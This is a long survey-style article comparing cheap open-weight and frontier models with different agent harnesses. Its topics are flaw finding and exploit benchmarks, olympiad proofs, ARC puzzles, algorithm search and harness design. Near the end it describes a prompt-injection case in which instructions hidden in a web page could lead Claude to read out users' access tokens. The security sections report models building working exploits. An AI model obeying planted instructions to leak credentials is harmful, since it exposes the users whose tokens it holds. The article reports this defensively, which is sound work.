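To reduce them, clearbluejar added a stage in which the same model traces each finding back to check whether an attacker could reach the code. This filter cut Gemma's 30 findings to five and GPT-OSS-20b's 21 to four. The known flaw wasn't among Gemma's original 30, so clearbluejar fed it in separately, and the filter kept it five times out of five. Gemma's five remaining findings seem, from their description, to be harmless code that only looks dangerous, which would mean the filter also discarded the one real defect among the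 original 30.

All of these experiments cost about $12, so the price of the model hardly matters. If a specialist needs an hour, at $100, to check each finding, reviewing 30 findings costs $3,000 and reviewing five costs $500. Skilled reviewers are also much harder to find than graphics cards. clearbluejar sells a course on building such systems, but published the code and results so others can repeat the work.

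### Mythos on the same benchmark

In the summer, publications began running headlines saying that an open-weight model had caught up with Mythos. SecureWorld's *Alert*, for example, reported that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding flaws, based partly on a Semgrep benchmark that Semgrep hadn't yet run on Mythos.

It did so in August, for Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026). The benchmark covers one type of flaw, in which a website fails to check whether a user is allowed to see a record, so that changing a number in a request can bring up somebody else's data. People had reviewed 275 possible cases in four codebases and judged 144 of them to be real. These are some of the results:

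| Model | Precision | Recall | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 80.0% | 13.9% | not known |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.6% | 16.0% | $4.29 |
| GLM-5.3 | 71.3% | 11.7% | $5.70 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.9% | 6.7% | $0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.0% | 23.5% | $18.60 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5% | 38.2% | $22.23 |

On these figures, GLM-5.2 scores higher than Mythos on both measures, and Mythos ranks 15th of 17 on recall. But the models weren't tested or graded in the same way. Mythos was available only inside Claude Security, an Anthropic product that checks for many types of flaw at once, while the other models ran with Semgrep's standard prompt. Semgrep also used a model to grade Mythos's answers and fixed matching rules to grade the others. Semgrep acknowledges these differences and says it is rerunning the tests because the choice of matching rule affected its results enough to warrant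 it.

The two recall figures also seem to be based on different totals. Mythos found 20 of 144 real flaws, or 13.9%. For GLM-5.2, Semgrep reports a cost of $4.29 per run and $0.23 per real flaw found, which works out to 19 flaws. That would be 16.0% of 119 flaws, but 13.2% of 144. So GLM-5.2 probably found one flaw fewer than Mythos, and it is safest to call the result a tie.

The same benchmark gives better evidence about harnesses. Semgrep ran GPT-5.6 Sol in three harnesses, and its recall was 6.5 times higher in the best than in the worst. The gap between models was smaller. With the standard prompt, the best model's recall was 5.7 times the worst model's (38.2% against 6.7%). In its worst harness, Sol found fewer flaws than Mythos. One of the harnesses is Semgrep's own product, and the company says it wants that product to do well.

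Firefox's developers have used both Mythos Preview and an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.6, to look for security flaws in the browser. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that work with Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 flaws in one release, and work with Mythos Preview led to fixes for 271 in a release soon after. In Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), the developers credit better harnesses as well as a better model, so the twelvefold increase doesn't measure the effect of the model alone. Mozilla doesn't sell a competing scanner, but it worked with Anthropic and had early access to Mythos.

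### Confirming a flaw

An input that crashes the program is usually enough to show that a memory flaw is real. If small models could produce such inputs, a harness could use them to remove false alarms automatically.

*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (November 2026) suggests that small models struggle to reproduce a flaw even after identifying it. The study tested twelve set-ups of open-weight models in one harness on ten known flaws, three times each. In almost all 360 runs, the model named the faulty function and the missing check. The set-ups differed in whether the model could turn this into an input that was correct to the last byte, and whether it learned from failed attempts. Models with fewer than 27 billion parameters solved none of the tasks that separated the good set-ups from the bad ones.

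The cheapest scanners can therefore produce only a list of possible vulnerabilities. A stronger model or a person has to work out which ones are real, as happened with AISLE's top 30 to 40 findings.

### Building a working attack

In May 2026, Mythos had a far larger lead at exploiting flaws than at finding them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on ExploitBench. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Bugcrowd, a company that connects businesses with security testers, built this benchmark from 41 repaired flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. The agent gets the flawed version and the repair, so it doesn't have to find the flaw. A program checks how far the agent gets on a scale of 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running code of its own choosing.

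All models ran in the same harness with the same limit on turns. Mythos Preview reached the last step on 21 of the 41 flaws, and no other model reached it on any. The open-weight GLM and Kimi models could cause crashes but got no further. Since the harness was the same, Mythos's lead came from the model. In a separate, proprietary harness, one other model reached the last step on two flaws, and Bugcrowd gives the same figure for GPT-5.5. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, and the benchmark's developers then verified the results.

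A second benchmark, ExploitGym, has 898 repaired flaws from a wider range of programs and lets each model use the harness its developer recommends. Within the two-hour limit, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 tasks, and Opus 4.6 did so in 15. Anthropic later reported a smaller experiment in which Mythos built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox repairs. Anthropic's public models, with their safeguards switched off, built some exploits, but fewer than Mythos.

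None of the replications from April had tested this. Fort asked models to describe how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and got some plausible plans, but didn't have them build or run anything. Vidoc Security didn't test exploitation either. The replications showed that other models could often find the flaws Mythos had found when a harness directed them to the right code. That is useful to defenders, but it doesn't conflict with Anthropic's claims about exploits.

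### An open-weight model catches up

AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, warned that the earlier progress of open-weight models didn't predict whether they would repeat Mythos's jump. In August 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that largely did. According to Z.ai's figures, reported by Baptista and Chen of Reuters, it was level with Mythos 5, a newer Anthropic model, at finding and confirming flaws, scoring 84.5% to 83.8% on the CyberGym benchmark. It was well behind on ExploitBench, with 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78.0%. The ExploitBench scores are presumably averages over the benchmark's 16 steps, and give credit for partial progress.

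Anthropic's own tests, like Z.ai's, indicated that GLM-5.3 had nearly closed the gap with the original Mythos. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, write that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that in 410 attempts on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built 50 complete exploits and Mythos Preview built 56. Both companies have reasons to emphasize what GLM-5.3 can do, since Z.ai gains from appearing close to Anthropic, and Anthropic argues that releasing such a model without strong safeguards is dangerous.

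KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench, and that GLM-5.3 more than doubled this score through further training of the same base model. That base model has more than 20 times as many parameters as either model clearbluejar tested. Some evidence also supports smaller models. Kumari describes a test in which the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, given public information about two known flaws, combined them into a working exploit. This cost $20.40 and took eight hours, with 20 minutes of a person's attention.

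A further test came from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group that doesn't sell security software. Developers often publish a repair in their public code before users receive the update, so attackers can use the repair to find the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned such repairs into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

A Russian account of the work, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), adds that each exploit took 12 to 48 hours. Each time, the model also had to rediscover an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. The researchers spent about $100,000 trying the same approach on Chrome but didn't get a working exploit.

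## Have results in mathematics, puzzles and algorithm search been reproduced more cheaply?

In mathematics, grid puzzles and algorithm search, checking an answer is usually much easier than finding one, so cheap reproductions should do better there than in security. Outsiders have matched several frontier results in these fields, sometimes within days. But some used a public frontier model instead of a small one. Others trained their model for the task, or learned from the original work that a solution existed and roughly where to look.

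### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets school students six problems, and each answer must be a full proof. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that unreleased models had solved five of the six, enough for a gold medal. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025), first posted the same month, reports that public models can do as well in the right harness. By October, Huang and Yang had solved five problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5.

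The harness consists almost entirely of prompts, with web search and code switched off:

1. **Draft.** The model writes a proof, under instructions to offer an honest partial result if it can't find a complete one.
2. **Improve.** The model reviews and extends its draft. Gemini can think for at most 32,768 tokens per call, too few for a typical Olympiad problem, so this step gives it a second allowance.
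3. **Check.** With a different prompt, the model acts as a grader and lists every error and every gap in the argument.
4. **Correct.** The model drops any mistaken complaints and revises the proof, which then goes back to the grader.
5. **Accept or reject.** The harness accepts a proof only if it passes five separate checks. If serious errors keep appearing, it rejects the proof.

MathArena, a project that tests models on new contests, had already given the same models a simpler kind of help. Each model wrote 32 proofs per problem and picked its best for human graders to mark. Gemini scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%, far below the 83% equivalent to solving five of six problems. The comparison didn't match the amounts of computation, since Huang and Yang repeated their whole procedure "some number of times". MathArena's later test of their published harness is more convincing. On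 a 2025 contest for university students, Gemini scored 94.5% with the harness and 57.7% without it.

A proof that needs no corrections takes at least seven calls: a draft, an improvement and five checks. At Google's price for Gemini 2.5 Pro of $10 per million output tokens, the thinking in those calls costs up to $2.30. The real cost per problem was higher, because the first drafts were mostly poor and needed several rounds of work.

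Huang and Yang didn't train the three models they used, and none of them was small. Knowing that answers existed gave the reproduction no advantage, because everyone knows that an Olympiad problem has an answer. The harness closed a gap between large companies' public and unreleased models, so the result isn't evidence about small models.

The Fields Model Initiative, a nonprofit group in Vienna, reports in its press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* that its small open model FM-Pochi-32B did well enough on Olympiad problems in summer 2026 for a bronze medal. Frontier models had reached gold-medal level a year earlier. Other small models may do better than FM-Pochi-32B.

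Frontier companies have meanwhile moved on to research problems. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. El País' *Cómo evaluar una IA para delegar tareas en empresas de software* reports that the machine-checkable version has more than 17 million lines and that several independent programs accepted it. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*. The two companies matched each other on the same day, but neither used a cheap model.

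### Grid puzzles

Sakana AI tested its tree search on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles. The solver has to work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid, with two guesses and no partial credit. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, keeps one hidden set of puzzles for testing commercial models and another for its yearly competition.

On 20 November 2025, two days after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, the startup Poetiq announced a record score from running the model in its own harness. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that ARC Prize verified the result and that Poetiq's system beat Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's own system for extended reasoning, at less than half the price. Poetiq used a refinement loop, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) defines as using feedback to repeatedly improve a program for one puzzle. Typically, the model writes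 its guess at the rule as code, the harness runs the code on the examples, and the model revises it based on the errors.

Poetiq's system was cheaper than Deep Think, but it cost 14 times as much per puzzle as Claude Opus 4.5, the best ordinary model that ARC Prize had verified by December 2025. Poetiq's system used Gemini 3 Pro, which was also a frontier model, so this was another case of a public model matching a company's more expensive system.

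Much smaller models have since caught up. Competition entries run offline for at most twelve hours on four Nvidia L4 chips, which have 96 gigabytes of memory in total. If each chip rents for a dollar an hour, a run over all 240 hidden puzzles costs $48, or 20 cents per puzzle. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, tested three open models under these limits. In December, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, had won that year's competition. The offline costs below are estimates from the assumed rent:

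| System | Date | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | Nov 2025 | 45% | $77.16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's harness | Nov 2025 | 54% | $30.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 alone | Dec 2025 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Best offline entry of 2025 | 2025 | 24.0% | about $0.20 |
| Qwen3.8-27B alone, no time limit | 2026 | 42.4% | $0.45 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, offline | Nov 2026 | 56.7% | about $0.20 |
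| Fields Model, offline | Dec 2026 | 91.25% | about $0.20 |

A year after Poetiq's result, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters (6 billion active), scored about the same for less than 1% of the price. Its 2.7-point lead is about three puzzles in a single run, so the two results are best treated as equal. The winning entry scored far higher than both.

Better small models explain a good part of this. Without a special harness, Qwen3.8-27B beat Opus 4.5's score from the year before at a fifth of the price. Nguyen and Trinh trained this model on 1,036 of its own correct solutions and built a harness around it. The harness limits how long the model thinks, has it write a program after each answer to test on the examples, and allows a long first attempt at every puzzle before retrying any. The training and harness together raised the offline score from 26.8% to 44.0%, and most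 of the gain came from the harness. But the untrained model scores 42.4% without a time limit, so the harness mainly recovered points lost to the limited hardware.

To fit Qwen3.8-Flash-Next into memory, the researchers removed about two fifths of its "experts", the separate parts of the network that each handle some of its work. They adapted this model to the task too, because they chose which experts to keep partly by seeing which ones it used on ARC training puzzles.

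Even a tiny model can do surprisingly well on puzzles if it is trained on them. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter model, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard, close to Opus 4.5's score a year earlier.

*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026) isolated the effect of a harness by using no puzzle training. It tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V3.2, with its built-in reasoning switched off, on the 400 public evaluation puzzles of the easier ARC-AGI-1. The model solved 15.5% when asked directly for the answer.

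In their harness, five "explorers" study the examples separately and describe the pattern in words. A "definer" reads all five and writes a Python function, which the harness runs on the examples. This raised the score to 57.5% at 25 cents per puzzle. In a more elaborate version, if the function fails, the definer can send out two new explorers with a summary of what went wrong. That version solved 67.25% of the puzzles at 62 cents each.

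In December 2024, a harness around Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 53.6% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at about $29 each. DeepSeek scored 67.25% on public puzzles, which are easier, but ARC Prize normally accepts a difference of no more than ten points between the two sets. Even if it were ten points lower, DeepSeek's score would be higher than Claude's, at about a fiftieth of the price.

Some of the harness's gain probably just restores the reasoning that the researchers had switched off. A prompt for structured reasoning doubled the model's score to 30% without any explorers, and removing the definer's scratchpad lowered the score by 5.75 points. Also, DeepSeek V3.2 is not a small model, although it is cheap.

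### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with simple video games whose rules and goals the player must discover. The Decoder reports that every frontier model scored below 1% at launch. With a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one in a test with Duke University.

By July, developers were reporting almost perfect scores on the public games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists one harness at 99.0% for $400. In that harness, a coding agent writes a program that simulates the game, checks the simulation and uses it to plan its moves. ARC Prize doesn't verify most of these scores and keeps them apart from its official ones, partly because developers can study the public games while they build a harness.

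The official ARC-AGI-3 harness held some models back. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% because the harness discarded its reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a score of 38.3% in a run that kept the reasoning and summarised old context. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet replied that it is fair to use general settings open to all customers, but not harnesses made for the benchmark.

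ARC Prize now reports official results from two kinds of harness, a minimal standard one that is the same for every model and one that uses the provider's own features for managing context. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives that model's best scores as 62.7% in the standard harness, for $26,000, and 99.9% in the provider's, for $19,000. Faisal reports that by December GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% in the standard harness and 100% in the provider's. Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking with 81.2%.

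Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition for offline systems with 72.56%. This is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's score in the standard harness, but Tufa's system was built for these games, while the standard harness is deliberately plain. With its provider's harness, Astra scores 27 points higher than Tufa's system. Tufa's June entry ran Qwen3.6-27B, which wrote and ran Python code to explore each game. ARC Prize reports that the team found hand-made tools made the model play worse. The team credited its progress to better base models and to showing the model images of the board.

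When the rules of a game are fixed, a small model can write much of its own harness. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) noted in *AutoHarness* that 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a chess competition came from illegal moves. They had Flash write code to prevent such moves, test it in the game and revise it over a few rounds. The finished code stopped every illegal move in 145 games, and Flash then outperformed the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

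Flash also wrote programs that play a whole game, so that no model has to run during play. On 16 one-player games, these programs earned a higher average reward than GPT-5.2, which was close to the frontier at the time. This is a real win for a small model, since Flash was not trained for these games. But each game needed its own code, and GPT-5.2 could presumably have written such programs too.

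### Searching for better algorithms

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves programs by trial and selection. Its code is closed, but OpenEvolve is an open system with the same design. *CreativeBench* (2026) describes a configuration of OpenEvolve that keeps up to 1,000 programs in five groups. In each round, the system picks a program, usually one of the better ones, asks a model to edit it, runs the result and stores it with its score. Every 50 generations, it moves some programs between groups so that good ideas spread without making all the groups alike. A run can last 10,000 rounds.

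A popular test is to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve reached a sum of 2.63586 with Google's Gemini 2.0 models. Six months later, *ThetaEvolve* (2025) reported a slightly better packing from an 8-billion-parameter model. ThetaEvolve can train the model further during the search, but the model beat AlphaEvolve's result even without that training. Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve had found a very similar packing with a group of six frontier models, so on this problem a small model matched much larger ones.

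The cost saving is harder to establish. AlphaEvolve is closed, so *CodeEvolve* (2025), another open system, could be compared only with AlphaEvolve's published results, not with a run of AlphaEvolve on the same budget.

Evolutionary search may matter less than it seems. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) reports that simpler methods perform comparably. Sakana's Robert Lange, one of ShinkaEvolve's developers, helped with the ShinkaEvolve runs, so a poor set-up is unlikely to explain the result. If simple methods do as well, much of the credit belongs to the people who choose a suitable problem and write the program that scores each attempt.

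That scoring program can also mislead the search. *The Little Scientist* (2026) ran OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve on one scientific task and found that all three scored in the same range. The final programs scored close to 1.0 on the measure that guided the search, but they scored only 0.58 to 0.60 on a separate benchmark or found nothing in real data. Programs from the middle of the same runs did better on these tests.

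Circle packing is also a modest target by the standards of late 2026. On 24 November, OpenAI published a proof that the best possible exponent for multiplying square matrices is exactly 2.25, settling a question open since 1969. The exponent determines how fast the work grows as the matrices get larger. Root.cz reports that OpenAI also found an algorithm for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, that needs asymptotically fewer operations than the standard one.

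### The advantage of knowing that a result is possible

A reproduction can be cheaper than the original even with the same model and harness. Suppose a team makes 300 attempts on each of ten open problems, and its model can solve only one of them, with a 1% chance of success per attempt. The team makes 3,000 attempts in total and has a 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) chance of solving that problem. A second team that reads about the success needs to make only the 300 attempts on that problem, at a tenth of the original cost.

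The original team also can't tell whether an unsolved problem is merely hard or beyond its model's reach. After 100 failures on a problem, the chance that it is within reach has fallen from 10% to about 4%, which is a good reason to stop. Somebody who knows that another model has solved it has more reason to continue. A published score helps in the same way, since anyone packing circles after May 2025 knew that a result of 2.63 could be improved.

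Knowing where to look helps even more, as it did for the models that received only the faulty function from FreeBSD. *EvoDuet* (2026) describes a system that searches the web while it works on scientific problems. According to its query logs, the system searched for ThetaEvolve's circle-packing code, including the file name and the starting arrangement of the circles. A good packing found after such a search is weak evidence that the system can discover one itself.

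Agno, a company that makes software for building agents, measured this effect on the public games of ARC-AGI-3. The cheap model Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.33 on its own and 96.42 when it received lessons from GPT-5.6's earlier runs, and it used a third as many tokens. This could save a company a lot of money on repeated work, but the frontier model has to do the work first.

Advance knowledge explains the scores on ARC-AGI-2's hidden puzzles least, because competitors can't look up the answers, though they can still learn from one another's methods. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* requires prizewinners to publish their solutions, and one of the three models that Nguyen and Trinh tested came from the team with the best offline score of 2025. Further training on real puzzles and better scheduling raised that model's average score from 29.0% to 33.1%.

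## Do the gains from a harness survive the next model?

Many parts of a harness compensate for a weakness in a particular model. A better model may make those parts useless, and the months of work that went into them would be lost. Some researchers expect this to happen to nearly all harnesses. Others think that each new model makes new kinds of harness worth building.

### The case that the gains are temporary

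Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay on 70 years of AI research, argues that general methods eventually outperform other methods because they can use more computation, which keeps getting cheaper. Researchers who want a quick improvement build their own knowledge of the problem into the program, which helps until a general method with more computation overtakes it. A harness that sets the steps a model takes also builds in human knowledge of this kind.

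Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's first reasoning models, took a similar view in a 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. He called harnesses a crutch and said that "the ideal harness is no harness". Developers had once built systems that called GPT-4o many times to get something like reasoning. Then OpenAI trained models to reason, and these models often did better without those systems. Brown expected the harnesses around reasoning models to become unnecessary too, and advised developers not to spend six months on something that might be obsolete in six months. He still thought harnesses were worth using in the meantime.

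More than a year after the interview, GPT-6 Astra still did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's own context management than with the standard harness.

### What developers removed

Anthropic gives the most detailed account of a harness shrinking. One of its engineers was working on a harness that builds a whole web application from a short request. An early version used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to rush to finish when its context window seemed nearly full, so the harness periodically cleared the context and started a new agent with notes from the last one. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this, and the engineer removed the resets.

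The harness still made Opus 4.5 build one feature at a time, and a separate run of Claude, the evaluator, tested each feature. With Opus 4.6, the engineer also stopped dividing the work into features. The model then worked coherently for over two hours on a music-making program, in a run that took about four hours and cost $124.

The engineer kept two parts of the harness, the planner and the evaluator. Without the planner to expand the request, the model built programs with fewer features. The evaluator now ran only after the model had finished building. It found that users of the music program couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record. The engineer concluded that the evaluator was worth its cost only on tasks near the limit of what the model could do alone. These findings rest on a few programs and one person's judgement of them. It was also hard to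 tell which parts still mattered. The engineer first removed many at once, which made the results worse, and then removed them one at a time.

Leaving an old part of a harness in place can do harm. OpenAI (2025) told developers in its guide to GPT-5-Codex to use short prompts and few tools, because the model had already learned in training many practices that developers used to spell out. Asking the model to introduce its work before starting could make it stop before the task was done. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* likewise tells developers adapting their own harness to remove requests for an upfront plan or status updates.

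### What stays useful

A better model can also make a part of the harness useful for the first time. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) gives an example from BrowseComp, the test of web research. When the context gets too long, the harness has the model summarise it and continue from the summary. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% regardless of its budget for this. With the same set-up, Opus 4.5 scored 68% and Opus 4.6 scored 84%. The newer models are presumably better at research in general, but Anthropic also credits them with being better at choosing what to remember.

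In another test on BrowseComp, Opus 4.6's score rose from 45.3% to 61.6% when it could write code to filter its tools' results before reading them. The harness no longer determined what the model read, but it had to provide a safe place to run the code.

Anthropic's engineer therefore expects that as models improve, different harnesses will become worthwhile, but not fewer. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that harnesses help weak models with simple tasks and let strong models take on complex ones. OpenAI's engineers seem to agree in practice. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes a team that spent five months building an internal product without writing any code by hand. Codex wrote the program, its tests, its documentation and its monitoring tools under human direction. Lopopolo estimates that this took a tenth of the usual time.

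Other parts of a harness are needed however capable the model is, because no model can deduce a company's spending limits or read a database that nobody has connected. Permissions matter more as agents do more. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that in an earlier design, the code Claude wrote ran in the same place as the user's access tokens, which work like passwords. An attacker who hid instructions in a web page only had to persuade Claude to read out the tokens.

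Anthropic moved the tokens out of reach of that code. Limiting what each token allowed instead would have meant guessing what Claude couldn't do with a limited token, and that guess gets riskier as Claude improves. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* adds that security became harder as agents ran for longer and interacted with more systems.

These protections will probably outlast any trick for keeping a model on task. But frontier models need them as much as small ones do, so they don't help a small model catch up.

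### Training a model with its harness

Developers can also train a model to do what a harness does. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks inside a harness, and training makes the behavior that led to success more likely. The model gets better at the tasks and at using that harness's tools and formats.

Codex's tool for editing files is an example. The model writes a patch that marks which lines to remove and add, with a few unchanged lines around them to show where the edit belongs. *Codex Models in Third-Party Harnesses* (Vaughan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's advice to use this exact tool because the model "has been trained to excel at this diff format". In many other harnesses, the model has to quote the old text exactly and then give the replacement, a format less familiar to a Codex model.

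This may be one reason OpenAI's models did worse in Claude Code in ShellBench, though nobody has isolated the effect of the edit format. Training in a harness doesn't guarantee an advantage there, since Arjmandi found no clear benefit from developers' own harnesses. A model can also do better with an unfamiliar format. In a newsletter, Floyd reports that the programmer Can Bölük devised a format in which the model refers to lines by short codes instead of repeating their text. The new format raised the share of successful edits by Grok Code Fast 1 from 6.7% to 68.3%.

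*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained both to solve tasks and to edit its own harness. On a text-classification test, it did about as well as Meta-Harness, which relies on a frontier model for the editing.

### Does a harness work with another model?

A harness that compensates for one model's quirks should do little for other models. *Meta-Harness* tested this on mathematics, with a harness that looks up similar problems in a collection of at least 500,000 solved ones and adds them to the prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 109 versions of the lookup code over 40 rounds of rewriting. The researchers chose the version that worked best with GPT-OSS-20b. That version sorts problems by keyword into combinatorics, geometry, number theory and everything else, and chooses examples differently for each group.

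They then ran the harness unchanged on 200 new Olympiad-level problems, with GPT-OSS-20b and four models that had played no part in the search. All five improved, by 4.7 points on average. GPT-OSS-20b gained 3.0 points and the other four about 5, so the harness wasn't tied to one model. But most of the gain came from simply looking up examples. A standard keyword search raised the average by 3.4 points, so the harness found over 40 rounds added only 1.3 points more. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, an ordinary search by meaning scored 37.1%, compared with 34.9% for the new harness.

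The paper also reports a search for a better harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The first six changes, mostly to the agent's instructions or how it finished a task, lowered the score. The seventh raised it by listing the machine's files, programming languages and other software in the first prompt. Such a list is useful to any model, although a strong one could find the same information in a few steps. The final harness scored 37.6% with Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 35.5% for the best earlier harness. That lead is about two tasks, and it may not hold on new ones because the researchers used the same 89 tasks for the search and the final score.

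*Meta-Harness* cites Sutton's essay to support automated search. When a program finds the harness, more computation and better models produce better harnesses, so the bitter lesson may apply more to hand-written harnesses than to harnesses in general.

*MemoHarness* (2026) moved a harness between models of very different strength. A search with GPT-5.3-Codex produced the harness, and six other models then used it on Terminal-Bench. The last column shows how far each model trailed GPT-5.3-Codex before and after, with both in the same harness:

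| Model | Original harness | New harness | Points behind GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 72.2% | 80.6% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.1% | 69.4% | 11.1 → 11.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.0% | 58.3% | 19.2 → 22.3 |
| GLM-5 | 50.0% | 73.3% | 22.2 → 7.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.0% | 53.8% | 22.2 → 26.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 44.4% | 52.8% | 27.8 → 27.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 33.3% | 44.4% | 38.9 → 36.2 |

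Every model improved, but only GLM-5 clearly caught up. Most of these scores are consistent with a test of 36 tasks, in which case a typical gain is just three more tasks solved.

These models all existed at the time of the search, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gains carry over to a later model. *Harness^2* (2026) comes closer to testing this. It refined a harness for Gemini 3.5 Flash and gave it unchanged to the later Gemini 3.7 Flash. The newer model gained only 0.3 points on programming but 6.4 on office work, so the answer may depend on the task. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 2.6 points on programming and 1.1 on office work. GLM-5 again benefited most, going from 58.5 to 75.8 on programming, which suggests that the usual harnesses suit it poorly.

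### Could each new model get a new harness?

A harness doesn't need to last if replacing it is cheap. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evo-Bench*, tested how well nine models can improve a harness for another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each started from a bare harness with a shell and had up to 20 rounds and 48 hours, with 160 tasks to practise on. The researchers scored the finished harnesses on 448 other tasks. These are some of the results:

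| Who wrote the harness | Search | Office | General | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 34.8 | 38.8 | 50.0 | 39.4 |
| People (one harness per field) | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

The best models produced harnesses nearly as good as the ones people had made. Most of the gain was in search, where the starting harness had no dedicated tools for searching the web or reading pages. Scores on office work barely improved. Sol's lead over people on general tasks was two tasks out of 64, from a single run. Huang and colleagues also chose tasks on which better harnesses had scored higher, so gains on ordinary work would probably be smaller.

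Sol's run cost over $500, but GLM-5.2 reached 43.5 overall for under $40. Even Qwen3.6-27B, which is small enough to run on one graphics card, achieved more than half of Sol's improvement. At these prices, a company could afford a new harness for every new model, which it would need whenever it switched small models.

The paper describes its harnesses as transferable, but the researchers ran a new search for each model. Their results show that the search method works repeatedly, but leave open whether a finished harness would work on another model. In one of those searches, Qwen3.7-Max wrote a harness for GLM-5.2 that raised GLM-5.2's overall score from 38.0 to 42.7 but cut its score on general tasks from 73.4 to 46.9. Kim and colleagues found a similar case, in which a harness raised average accuracy but made the agent worse at hard problems.

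Stricter rules for accepting harness changes may help. In *Self-Harness* (2026), three models each revised their own harness on three benchmarks, and scores rose in all nine cases. The program kept an edit only if it didn't lower performance on either the practice tasks or a separate set.

### Where the "sixfold" figure comes from

Articles about harnesses often say that changing the harness can change a model's score by a factor of six. Floyd, for example, describes the figure as "documented across agent research" and cites *Meta-Harness*. That paper took it from *SWE-Bench Mobile* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on 50 tasks from the iPhone app of the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu.

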